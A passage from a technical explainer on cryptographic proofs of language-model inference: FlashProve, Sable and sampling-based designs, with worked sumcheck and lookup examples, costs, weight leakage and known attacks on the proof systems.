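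Small differences like these sometimes change the chosen token. On two sets of text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the integer model's greedy token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A provider that serves the 16-bit model might have to prove that all 100 tokens of a reply were the integer model's greedy choices. If mismatches were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, it would succeed for fewer than one in a thousand such replies. The mismatch rate may be lower on the model's own replies, where the next token is often more predictable than in an encyclopedia article, but a strict check would still reject many replies from honest providers.

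### From the commitment to a checked proof

FlashProve is built from interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends long strings and the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions. A Merkle tree, which condenses a string into one short hash, stops the prover from changing the string later. The Fiat–Shamir transform chooses the positions. The steps are:

1. The provider encodes the weights, mixes in random values and publishes a commitment. This takes about 39 minutes on one GPU, and each client downloads 6.5 MB once.
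2. The server answers requests in the usual way and stores them.
3. The prover later runs a batch of stored requests through the integer model and commits to the intermediate values.
4. A series of sumchecks reduces the claims about the layers to claims about a few values in the committed data. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, puts the number of sumchecks at about 2,000 per inference.
5. The prover opens the encoded data at random positions, with hashes showing that the opened values belong to the commitments.
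6. The client checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

The encoding in step 1 is a Reed–Solomon code. It treats the data as values of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at many other points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so if the list is twice as long as the data, changing one weight changes at least half of the list. Checking a few dozen random positions is therefore very likely to reveal the change.

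A sumcheck for the four-weight model from the Artemis example shows what happens in step 4. The weights are $(3, 5, 2, 7)$, the input is $(1, 2, 0, 1)$ and the prover claims that the output is 20. Number the four positions by two bits $a$ and $b$, and write the weights and inputs as

$$w(a,b) = 3 + 2a - b + 3ab, \qquad x(a,b) = 1 + a - b.$$

At $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, these formulas give the four weights and the four inputs. The claim is that the products $w(a,b)\,x(a,b)$ at those points add up to 20. All arithmetic is again modulo 97.

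1. The prover adds the products for $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ and sends the result, $g(a) = 3 + 7a + 7a^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 17 = 20$.
2. The verifier picks a random $a$, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 143$, which is 46 modulo 97. The prover sends the product at $a = 4$, which is $h(b) = 55 + 44b - 11b^2$. The verifier checks that $h(0) + h(1)$ is also 143.
3. The verifier picks a random $b$, say 3, and computes $h(3) = 88$. It knows the input, so it can work out $x(4,3) = 2$ itself. The claim is therefore true only if $w(4,3) = 44$, and the prover opens the commitment to show that it is.

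A prover who claimed 21 would have to send a false $g$ in the first step. A false $g$ can agree with the true one at at most two points, so a random $a$ would almost always leave the prover with another false claim to defend. The method saves nothing with four weights, but a sum over a billion weights takes only 30 rounds.

All of this relies on a hash function, BLAKE2b, and uses no elliptic curves. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that Anthropic expects the proofs to resist quantum computers for this reason. The hash also avoids the secret setup that KZG commitments require, which would let an insider who kept the secret open a commitment to a second model.

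### Why a commitment wears out

In the example, $g$, $h$ and the value 44 all reveal something about the weights. A zero-knowledge sumcheck hides this by adding random polynomials to the messages, and the prover can draw new ones for every proof. But the encoded weights are hidden only by the random values that the provider mixed in at the start. Artemis solves this problem of reused commitments with fresh masks.

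Suppose a provider wants to hide the weights $w_0 = 3$ and $w_1 = 5$. It picks one random value $s$, takes the polynomial $p$ with $p(0) = 3$, $p(1) = 5$ and $p(2) = s$, and commits to the list $p(10), p(11), \ldots$. Opening $p(10)$ reveals nothing, because each of the 97 possible values of $s$ gives a different $p(10)$. But if a later proof opens $p(11)$, a client can combine the two values so that $s$ cancels:

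$$9\,p(11) - 11\,p(10) = 9w_0 - 11w_1 = -28 \pmod{97}.$$

If the weights are 4-bit integers from 0 to 15, only 4 of the 256 possible pairs satisfy this equation.

FlashProve's commitment can therefore serve at most 688,127 batches. With 24 requests in a batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which agrees with the roughly 16 million given in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, by Pogorelec (2026). A provider that proved requests one at a time would exhaust the commitment after 688,127 requests. *Sable* estimates that its proofs, which aren't zero-knowledge, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 of them.

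The limit adds little computation. One GPU would need nearly five years to prove that many batches, and a thousand GPUs would need 42 hours, whereas making a new commitment takes 39 minutes. Showing that the model has stayed the same is harder, because the new commitment is also hiding and a client can't see whether it contains the same model as the old one. Unless the provider proved that the two match, clients would have to trust it every time. Song proposes a commitment that serves any number of proofs.

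### Experts, streaming and batches

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network called a router selects which of them process each token. Each token uses only 16.15 billion of the model's 400.7 billion parameters, or 4%. The commitment covers all the parameters, but the prover's work grows with the number in use. A dense model of the same size, which uses every weight for every token, would need about 25 times as much arithmetic. The computation FlashProve has proved is therefore comparable to that of a dense model with about 16 billion parameters, not 400 billion.

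Even so, the prover needs access to all the weights, since different tokens use different experts. The quantized weights take up 232 GB, but the GPU has only 80 GB of memory. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host's memory, about 290 GB in all, and passes them through the GPU in layer-sized segments.

Proving after serving allows much more parallel work. A server generates a reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Once the reply exists, the prover can process all its positions together, as a server does when it first reads a prompt. It can also share the cost of loading the weights among many requests. Razzaq gives throughputs from the project's performance guide for three batch sizes, and the times below follow from them:

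| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time per batch | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

The proving times for batches of 1 and 24 requests fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds plus 7 seconds per request. Larger batches therefore save little more time per request, and according to the guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB. The client has to wait for a batch to fill and then almost four more minutes, so FlashProve suits later audits better than checking a reply before anyone reads it.

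### What the proofs cost

The headline rate of about 110 tokens per second, on one Nvidia H100 with 24 CPU cores, counts every token the prover processes. *Sable* reports 223 seconds for a batch of 24 windows containing 24,576 tokens, which matches that rate. Most of these tokens are prompt or earlier text. Under the default policy, a batch certifies 24 output tokens, or about one every 9 seconds.

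Each proof is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds with one, so a client gains little from extra threads. For the reply of 300 tokens, certifying each token separately would take 46 minutes of GPU time, 5.6 GB of proofs and 85 minutes of checking. The whole-reply policy avoids most of this, but its guarantee for each token is weaker.

The team compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running Maverick in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving did across the runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The ratio rises with load because a busy server uses its GPUs more efficiently. A provider that wanted to prove everything it served would need roughly 70 to 95 GPUs for proving for each GPU that answers requests.

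FlashProve is still much faster than earlier systems. The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to the Anthropic post that Constantin cites. FlashProve takes 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens in batches of 24, which is about 5,700 times faster, and 57 seconds when it proves a single request. *Sable* also compares it with zkLLM, an earlier system that proved a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve was 54 times faster per token and active parameter, although part of the difference comes from its newer GPU.

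The short context limits how well these numbers apply to commercial use, where conversations and documents often run to many thousands of tokens. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a window 16 times as long needs about 256 times as much work for attention and 16 times as much for most of the rest. Attention is a small part of the total work at 1,024 tokens, but the work per token would be higher in a long conversation, and nobody has measured how much higher for FlashProve.

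### What Lean proves and what it leaves to tests

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped to build FlashProve, and its design choices can be hard to audit. Constantin says this is why the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. According to 杨, Claude did much of the writing, coding, testing and review, and Lean files make up about 95% of the repository, or nearly 400 MB. No person could check that much line by line. Lean checks every step of the reasoning, so people can focus on whether the definitions and theorems express the intended guarantees.

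The theorems cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that the verifier almost always accepts an honest prover's proof. Soundness means that a prover who doesn't know suitable weights has almost no chance of getting a proof accepted. If the soundness theorem defines rounding correctly, a protocol without the range check on remainders could not satisfy it, because the proof of soundness would fail where it had to rule out 11 and 134.

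The evidence for the software is weaker. The repository contains a prover, a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The C++ verifier gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof, but there is no proof that it always will. An attacker would look for the kind of malformed proof that the tests missed. A client with reason for suspicion can also run the Lean verifier.

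The prover, written in C++ and CUDA, has been through testing and ordinary code review, but nobody has formally verified it. This is a greater risk for the provider than for the client, because the soundness theorem holds whatever program a cheating prover runs. If a bug made the prover reuse its random values, the proofs could leak the weights while every verifier continued to accept them.

Pogorelec notes that Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to compare them by hand, and the team supplies an interactive visualizer to help. Several of the attacks on Sancus exploited this kind of mismatch.

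### Proposed uses

Anthropic suggests using the proofs in consumer products, for internal security, and to check whether companies comply with AI pacing requirements, which would limit how fast the most capable systems advance. A customer of a routing service could confirm that it got the model it paid for, and an outside evaluator could confirm that the public is getting the same model the evaluator tested. A lab could check its own inference servers for tampering, because an attacker who controlled a server still couldn't produce valid proofs for altered replies.

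Regulators could use FlashProve's proofs to check that a provider serves only approved models. The proofs could also help them check that the provider's chips are answering requests and not training a new system. For that, they would need a way to account for the rest of the chips' computing time, because a proof shows only that the committed model gives a certain answer.

An auditor wouldn't have to request a proof of every reply. Because the prover works from stored requests, the auditor could wait until the provider had answered and then choose one reply in 10,000 at random. Proving a reply takes 95 times as much GPU time as serving it, so this would add about 1% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider had used another model for 10% of one million replies, there would be a more than 99.99% chance that the 100 chosen replies included at least one of them. A check of a single token could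 still easily miss the substitution, because two models often agree on the next word. The auditor would need to use the whole-reply policy or check several tokens from each chosen reply.

### Limitations and criticism

Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress". Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists the main restrictions: greedy decoding, integer arithmetic, a context of 1,024 tokens, proofs that arrive only after the reply, and no formal link between the C++ verifier and the protocol. The restriction to greedy decoding is enough to exclude most chat services.

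*Sable* adds that FlashProve's tests include no task benchmark. The mismatch rates on WikiText-2 measure how often the integer model picks a different word, but a different word may be a harmless synonym or a wrong digit in a calculation. A provider would want to know the integer model's scores on mathematics or general knowledge before using it.

Song, whose competing design keeps the provider's ordinary serving software, makes two main objections. The first is the cost, which Song puts at 71 to 93 times that of processing the same text on an ordinary server. Anthropic's own figures support this objection. The second is that providers do not serve the integer model, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Such failures also threaten the secrecy of the weights because they depend on values inside the network. A client who sends enough requests and notes which ones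 fail can learn something that the proofs themselves conceal. A provider could avoid these failures by serving the integer model, but every customer would then get answers from an approximation of the original model.

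## Sable: proving a whole reply bit for bit

In *Sable*, Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai accepts that tradeoff. The provider serves the integer model itself, so the proof applies to exactly the text the client receives. One proof covers a complete reply. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg intends it for auditors of open-weight models.

### The statement

A Sable proof concerns five public items: a commitment $C_W$ to the weights, a decoding policy, a prompt $x$, a reply $y$ and a nonce $n_c$ chosen by the client. The policy sets the temperature (how random the choice of words is), the maximum length and the stop tokens with which the model ends a reply. The prover shows that the committed weights turn $x$ into $y$ under this policy, using the random seed

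$$r = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{"seed"} \,\|\, n_c \,\|\, C_W \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(x) \,\|\, \text{policy}),$$

where $\|$ joins the items into one string.

A server that chose the seed itself could rerun the model with new seeds until it got a favorable answer. If the model names the server's business partner in 10% of its answers, 22 tries would produce at least one such answer 90% of the time, and the server would need a proof only for the answer it sent. Because $r$ depends on the client's nonce, the server gets only one answer per request. It can still refuse to reply, and it gets another answer if the client tries again with a new nonce. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send nonces only to a server that has committed itself to answering.

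The statement also includes a stopping rule: a reply may not contain a stop token before its end, and it must either end with one or reach the maximum length. Suppose a client asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model answers "Yes, unless you have kidney disease." Without the rule, the server could send only "Yes", and the proof would pass because the model did produce that token. The client also has to check the policy, since a maximum length of one token would let the server cut the reply short in the same way.

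The client must not rely on the server for $C_W$ or for the digest that fixes the lookup tables and other constants. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute both from the published files. As with FlashProve, the client also needs to see any hidden prompt.

### Why floating-point inference has no single right answer

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

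Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, in a 2025 post quoted by Simon Willison, traced most of the variation in language models' answers to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and its GPU code may split the same sum differently depending on the batch size. The resulting tiny differences can change which token scores highest, and every later token depends on that choice. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, and that GPU code written to be independent of batch size made all runs match, with an overhead of about 34%. A proof of such a computation would still have to reproduce every floating-point rounding in the right order.

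### An integer transformer

Sable's integer model multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations (the network's intermediate values) and adds the products as whole numbers, so the order of the additions no longer affects the result. The model applies the scales once, after the sum, by dividing by a power of two. It always rounds halves up, so 2.5 becomes 3 and −2.5 becomes −2.

Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares, uses a table of exponentials, as in FlashProve. A second table, of reciprocals, replaces the division by the total. The program that computes the exponentials rounds each one to the nearest integer, using 60-digit arithmetic for the close cases, so all computers get the same entries.

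Sampling uses another table of exponentials, in which the most likely token gets 4,096. If two other tokens get 2,048 and 1,024, the total is 7,168. The seed supplies a fraction, say 0.7, and $0.7 \cdot 7{,}168$ rounds down to 5,017. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 6,143, so the model must output the second. A token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one gets 0 and can never appear.

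Some inputs could push an intermediate value out of its allowed range, and the model then has no defined output. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 deliberately strange sequences. Someone who knows the weights might still be able to construct one.

### When arithmetic wraps around

Sable works modulo the prime $p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, or 2,130,706,433. Numbers below $p$ fit in one machine word, which makes the prover fast, but a transformer's intermediate values come close to $p$. The largest sums in a linear layer have $2^{15}$ terms, each a product of two 8-bit integers. A product is at most $127^2 = 16{,}129$, so a sum can reach 528,515,072, just under $2^{29}$.

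That is a quarter of the prime, so the sum itself doesn't wrap around. The danger comes in the next step, which divides the sum by $2^k$. The prover supplies the rounded result $c$, and the proof checks that

$$0 \le \mathit{sum} + 2^{k-1} - 2^k c < 2^k.$$

Only the correct $c$ satisfies this over the integers, but other values can satisfy it modulo $p$. For example, if the sum is 0 and $k = 24$, the correct result is 0, but $c = 127$, the largest signed 8-bit value, also passes the check. Since $127 \cdot 2^{24} = p - 1$, the middle expression equals $2^{23} - (p - 1)$, which is $2^{23} + 1$ modulo $p$ and lies between 0 and $2^{24}$. A server could therefore turn zeros into 127s inside the network and still produce valid proofs.

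Sable prevents this by capping $k$ at 22 in the step that produces such 8-bit values, which keeps every term small enough. Other steps have their own bounds, and Solberg proves that within them each relation holds modulo $p$ only if it holds over the integers. The test suite includes forgeries that exploit missing bounds. One changes every token that a small test model generates. The verifier rejects this forgery, but would accept it if the relation were written in a more obvious form that wraps around. The proof that the list of bounds is complete is handwritten, like the Sancus proof, and Solberg leaves a machine-checked version to future work.

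### Following one matrix product

Suppose a layer multiplies the activations $A$ of two tokens by the weights $B$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = AB = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 7 \\ 9 & 16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier needs to check that $C$ is correct without computing the product. All arithmetic is modulo 97, although the numbers below are easier to follow unreduced.

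1. The verifier picks a random number for the rows, say 4, and one for the columns, say 3. It combines the two rows of $C$ with the factors $1 - 4 = -3$ and $4$, which gives $(12, 43)$. It then combines these two numbers with the factors $1 - 3 = -2$ and $3$, which gives 105.
2. If $C = AB$, the same factors applied to the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$ must lead to the same number. The rows of $A$ combine to $(9, -2)$ and the columns of $B$ to $(11, -3)$, and $9 \cdot 11 + (-2)(-3) = 105$.
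3. The prover shows this with a sumcheck. It sends $g(k) = (9 - 11k)(11 - 14k)$, multiplied out as $99 - 247k + 154k^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 99 + 6 = 105$.
4. The verifier picks a random $k$, say 2, and computes $g(2) = 221$. The prover says that the values behind it are $-13$ for $A$ and $-17$ for $B$, and the verifier checks that their product is 221. The prover opens the weight commitment to confirm $-17$. The value $-13$ becomes a claim about the output of the previous step.

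A wrong $C$ would pass step 1 with probability at most 2/97, and Sable draws these random numbers from a field of about $2^{124}$ elements. The prover then handles the claim about $A$, so the proof works backwards from the reply to the prompt.

The method also reduces the prover's work. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications, but the sumcheck needs only a few million operations once the product is known. Commitments, lookups and rounding checks take up almost all the proving time, even though matrix products account for most of the computation in ordinary inference.

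### Following one table lookup

In a small example, a table lists the outputs 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The prover has looked up input 1 twice and input 3 once, and must show that it used the outputs 4, 4 and 1.

1. The prover commits to the pairs $(1,4)$, $(1,4)$ and $(3,1)$, and to how often it used each row of the table: 0, 2, 0 and 1 times.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair $(u, v)$ into the single number $u + 10v$. The table becomes 80, 41, 22 and 13, and the lookups become 41, 41 and 13.
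3. The verifier picks a random $Z$, say 50. The prover must show that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_t \frac{m_t}{Z - t},$$

where the $a_i$ are the lookups, the $t$ are the table entries and $m_t$ is the count for entry $t$. Both sides are $2/9 + 1/37$, or 32 modulo 97. (Dividing by 9 modulo 97 means multiplying by 54, because $9 \cdot 54 = 486$ leaves a remainder of 1.)

If the prover had used output 4 for input 3, that lookup would become 43. The left side would be $2/9 + 1/7$, or 25, and the right side would still be 32. Changing the counts wouldn't help, because the prover must commit to them before it knows $Z$, and no choice works for more than a few values of $Z$.

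To compute these long sums, the prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on until one fraction remains. These additions form a tree, and the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, checks each level with a sumcheck.

Wraparound is a risk here too. If a prover repeated the false lookup 97 times, the copies would add $97/(Z - 43)$, which is zero modulo 97, so the check would miss the error. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times its prime. Solberg therefore splits them into chunks of at most $2^{30}$ lookups, each with its own counts.

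### Speed and size

Solberg measured the prover on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory:

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 sequences of 4,096 | 253 s | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 s | 165 MiB | 27 s |
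| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |

The token counts include the prompt, and the model generated only 16 tokens of each sequence in these tests. The split between prompt and generated text hardly matters, because the prover runs the finished text through the model in one pass.

For Qwen2.5-32B, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own serving engine. Proving 4,096 tokens took about 90 times as long as generating that many with SGLang, a widely used serving program, running an 8-bit floating-point version of the model. At a public rental price of \$2.50 per GPU-hour, that proof costs 6.4 cents. An auditor might accept this price and a 135 MiB download, but a chat service couldn't attach such a proof to every message.

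Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by recursion, which means proving that the verifier accepted a long proof and sending only the new, shorter one. The verifier's hashing would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens, but the circuit for the rest of the verifier doesn't exist yet.

### What exactness costs in accuracy

The client gets answers from the integer model, so its quality matters more than how fast it is to prove. Solberg compared it with the original 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B and with an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version:

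| Measure | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | Integer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 5.15 | 5.19 | 5.58 |
| Same greedy token as the 16-bit model | – | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

The integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is 8.3% higher than the original's. The two models' tokens differ at 13.7% of positions, but the integer model's scores on the two benchmarks are only 1.4 and 0.6 points lower.

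For the Qwen3 models, the losses are at most 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. Part of the GSM8K loss comes from a change of style that the benchmark score alone would not reveal. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step musing, compared with 92 for the original, and such answers were correct less often.

The main known cause of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B is the 8-bit precision of the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares. Using 12 bits would remove 37% of the gap, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384.

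Serving the integer model is reasonably fast. Solberg's engine generated 27.5 tokens per second for a single user, against 25.3 for the 8-bit version in SGLang. With 32 simultaneous users, it reached 79% of SGLang's rate but took 2.7 times as long to process their prompts.

### How the proofs give away the weights

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a little more of the committed weights. The prover encodes every column of $2^{23}$ weights as a list of $2^{24}$ numbers, and any half of the list determines the column. The list consists of $2^{22}$ groups of four, and each proof opens 153 groups at random positions. A client who collects proofs will have seen half of the groups after about

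$$\frac{2^{22} \ln 2}{153} \approx 19{,}000$$

proofs. It can then recover every weight by solving linear equations. At 6.4 cents each, that many proofs would cost about \$1,200 to make, a tiny price for a commercial model.

The proofs also reveal parts of the computation on the prompt, so a provider that combined several clients' requests in one proof to save time would expose each client's text to the others. For closed models, Solberg would need a hiding commitment, masked messages, and a proof that the committed weights lie in the allowed 8-bit range. Without this proof, a dishonest provider could commit to larger values and reintroduce the wrap-around problem. With open weights, anyone can check the range directly.

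### zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) was the first proof system designed specifically for language models. It hid the weights and produced proofs of less than 200 kB that took 1 to 3 seconds to check. It already combined sumchecks with the fraction identity for lookups.

Sun and colleagues also kept the exponential table small by splitting each input into digits, so that $e^{-347}$ becomes $e^{-300} \cdot e^{-40} \cdot e^{-7}$. Three tables with ten entries each then replace one with a thousand. To avoid proving the softmax division, the prover supplies a shift for each row of scores, and the proof checks that the resulting shares add up to one.

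In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved inference for a much smaller model, GPT-2, in under 25 seconds on ordinary processors, with a proof of 101 KB. The prover supplies the results of divisions and square roots, and a single range check confirms each one. The team also merged neighbouring rounding steps to reduce the number of checks.

Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM. Newer hardware accounts for part of this difference, and zkLLM also had to hide the weights. Solberg mainly criticizes both earlier systems for approximating functions such as softmax without defining exactly which integer result the server must return.

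Like Sable, DeepProve covers every generated token. It comes from Lagrange and several universities and appeared at a 2026 security conference. It proves GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and Google's Gemma 3 at about 86, and a client can check a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to up to 1,855 tokens per minute. The DeepProve team describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and says that zkLLM covers only specific components of inference, such as softmax. DeepProve's proofs are much faster to check than Sable's, but Sable has handled a model with 32 billion parameters on a single GPU.

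### What the soundness figure assumes

Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at $2^{-103.4}$. A cheater who evaluates the hash function $2^{64}$ times would succeed with probability at most about $2^{-39.4}$, or one in 700 billion. This is slightly above the limit of $2^{-40}$ that Song set for FlashProve-Next. One step of the analysis, concerning commitments to columns of different lengths, combines published theorems in a way that no single theorem covers. But Solberg estimates that step's error at about $2^{-159}$, so the estimate would have to be far too low to affect the result.

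A larger assumption is that the hash function in the Fiat–Shamir transform behaves like a random function. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this assumption can fail for a standard proof system based on GKR. For every hash function, they could construct a computation and a convincing proof of a false result about it. Earlier examples of such failures all involved protocols designed to fail.

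In this attack, the computation being proved evaluates the hash function, so it can predict the verifier's supposedly random choice and make a false claim pass for exactly that choice. A security proof that treats the hash as random doesn't cover this attack, because a truly random function has no program that a computation could contain.

Khovratovich and colleagues went further by showing that, for any program and any desired output, they can construct a second program that always behaves like the original but for which they can prove that output. A client therefore needs to know more than that a program computes the right function, because any guarantee has to depend on how the program is written.

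Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the examples highly contrived and expects no real-world break. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), worries more about the idealized models, which he says can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world.

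Sable's server has little opportunity for this attack because it doesn't write the program. The published definition fixes every step of the integer model, and the client checks the definition's digest. The steps are sums, roundings and table lookups, and none of them evaluates the proof's hash function. The planned recursive version will lose that last protection, because its program has to evaluate the hash function to check the first proof. The risk would be greater if a provider designed the program for its own secret architecture, since clients would have to trust a program written by the party they want to check.

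An auditor could avoid the assumption by sending the random choices itself, since the interactive protocol doesn't need a hash to generate them. But a proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 such choices, most of them in successive rounds, so the auditor and the prover would have to exchange hundreds of thousands of messages.

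## Proving a random sample of the computation

FlashProve and Sable prove every step of a model's run, which takes at least 40 times as long as the run. Several designs from 2026 prove only a random sample of the steps. The server first commits to the whole trace, meaning the inputs and outputs of every step, and only then learns which steps it must prove. If the server knew the sample in advance, it could compute those steps correctly and make up the rest.

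Suppose a fraction $s$ of the trace is bad and the challenge picks $k$ steps independently. Each pick misses the bad part with probability $1 - s$, so the whole sample misses it with probability

$$(1 - s)^k.$$

If a provider skipped a fifth of the steps, ten random samples would all miss the skipped steps with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, and fifty would all miss them with probability about 1 in 70,000. These probabilities don't depend on the model's size, which is the main attraction of sampling. But if only a single step out of a million is bad, fifty samples have a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding it.

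### What retries cost

With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the server derives the sample by hashing its own commitment, so a cheater can privately retry until it gets a sample it likes. With $Q$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most $Q(1-s)^k$. Keeping this below an error target $\varepsilon$ requires

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-s)}.$$

Take $s = 0.5$, $Q = 2^{64}$ and $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$. Then $2^{64} \cdot 2^{-k}$ must be at most $2^{-40}$, so $k$ must be at least 104. Song uses these values in FlashProve-Next but takes 105 samples, because half of the error budget goes to other ways the proof could fail, which leaves $2^{-41}$ for sampling. The system samples from three separate pools, so a proof needs 315 samples. Catching smaller bad fractions takes more:

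| Bad fraction to catch | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Even when the sample is large, a cheater could accept an unfavorable one and instead retry the random choices that come later in the proof, such as the challenges of a sumcheck. Each of those choices therefore needs a similarly tiny chance of failure, and FlashProve-Next draws them from a field with about $2^{192}$ elements.

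If the sample is small, an attacker can quickly retry until it misses every invalid part. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) altered the values passed between two parts of an honest GPT-2 run, which invalidated 2 of the 25 parts that could be sampled. Checking ten parts should catch this 65% of the time, but the attacker needed only three attempts on average, each taking 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

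The remedy is to let an auditor or a public source of randomness choose the sample after the server has committed. The server must also be limited to one commitment per request, or it could register many and later use whichever one happened to suit the challenge. Song's version with an outside seed allows for $2^{30}$ attempts, aims for an error of $2^{-20}$, and needs only 51 samples per pool, or 153 in total.

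### Proving a few chunks of a large model

Lim and Yong divide a transformer into chunks, about two per block, and commit to the activations at every boundary. Neighboring chunks share a boundary commitment, so the server can't give one value as the output of a chunk and another as the input of the next. The proof always covers the chunk that processes the prompt and the chunk that produces the answer, plus a random selection of the others. The two fixed chunks tie the proof to the request, but checking only these chunks would let a server invent an intermediate state and run the last chunk on it honestly.

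They measured the cost of different sample sizes on a single run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 47 chunks. The last column follows from the sample size:

| Random chunks | Chunks proved | Commitment and proving time | Proof size | Chance of catching one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
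| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

The largest test was one run of Llama-2-70B with a maximum context of eight tokens. The server committed to the boundaries of all 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. Nobody has proved all 163 with this system. Producing the trace took another 13.5 hours because the integer version of the model ran on ordinary processors. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and checking it took 46.3 seconds and did not require the weights. Only three of the five chunks were chosen at random, from 161 candidates, so a single bad candidate would have escaped detection 98% of the time. If half of the candidates had been bad, the sample would have caught the server with probability 87.5%.

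The weights account for most of the proving time, so proving several short requests together takes less time per request. Proving twelve TinyLlama requests together took 181.9 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one alone. But all twelve share one random sample, so the client gets one chance to catch a bad chunk instead of twelve.

A low detection rate can still deter a provider that faces a large enough penalty. Lim and Yong calculate that at a detection rate of 3 in 161, the penalty must be at least 54 times what the provider gains by cheating, or 537 times if auditors check only a tenth of the replies. These figures assume that the provider corrupts one chunk. A provider that swaps the whole model to save money corrupts many more chunks, so it is much easier to catch.

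Like those of FlashProve and Sable, their proofs concern a fixed-point version of the model. The fixed-point version of TinyLlama chose the same next token as the floating-point original at about 85% of 334,705 positions in Wikipedia text. There is no such figure for the 70B model. The prototype doesn't hide the weights, and it uses a KZG setup that the researchers generated themselves, which is adequate only for measuring speed.

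### Opening a path instead of proving it

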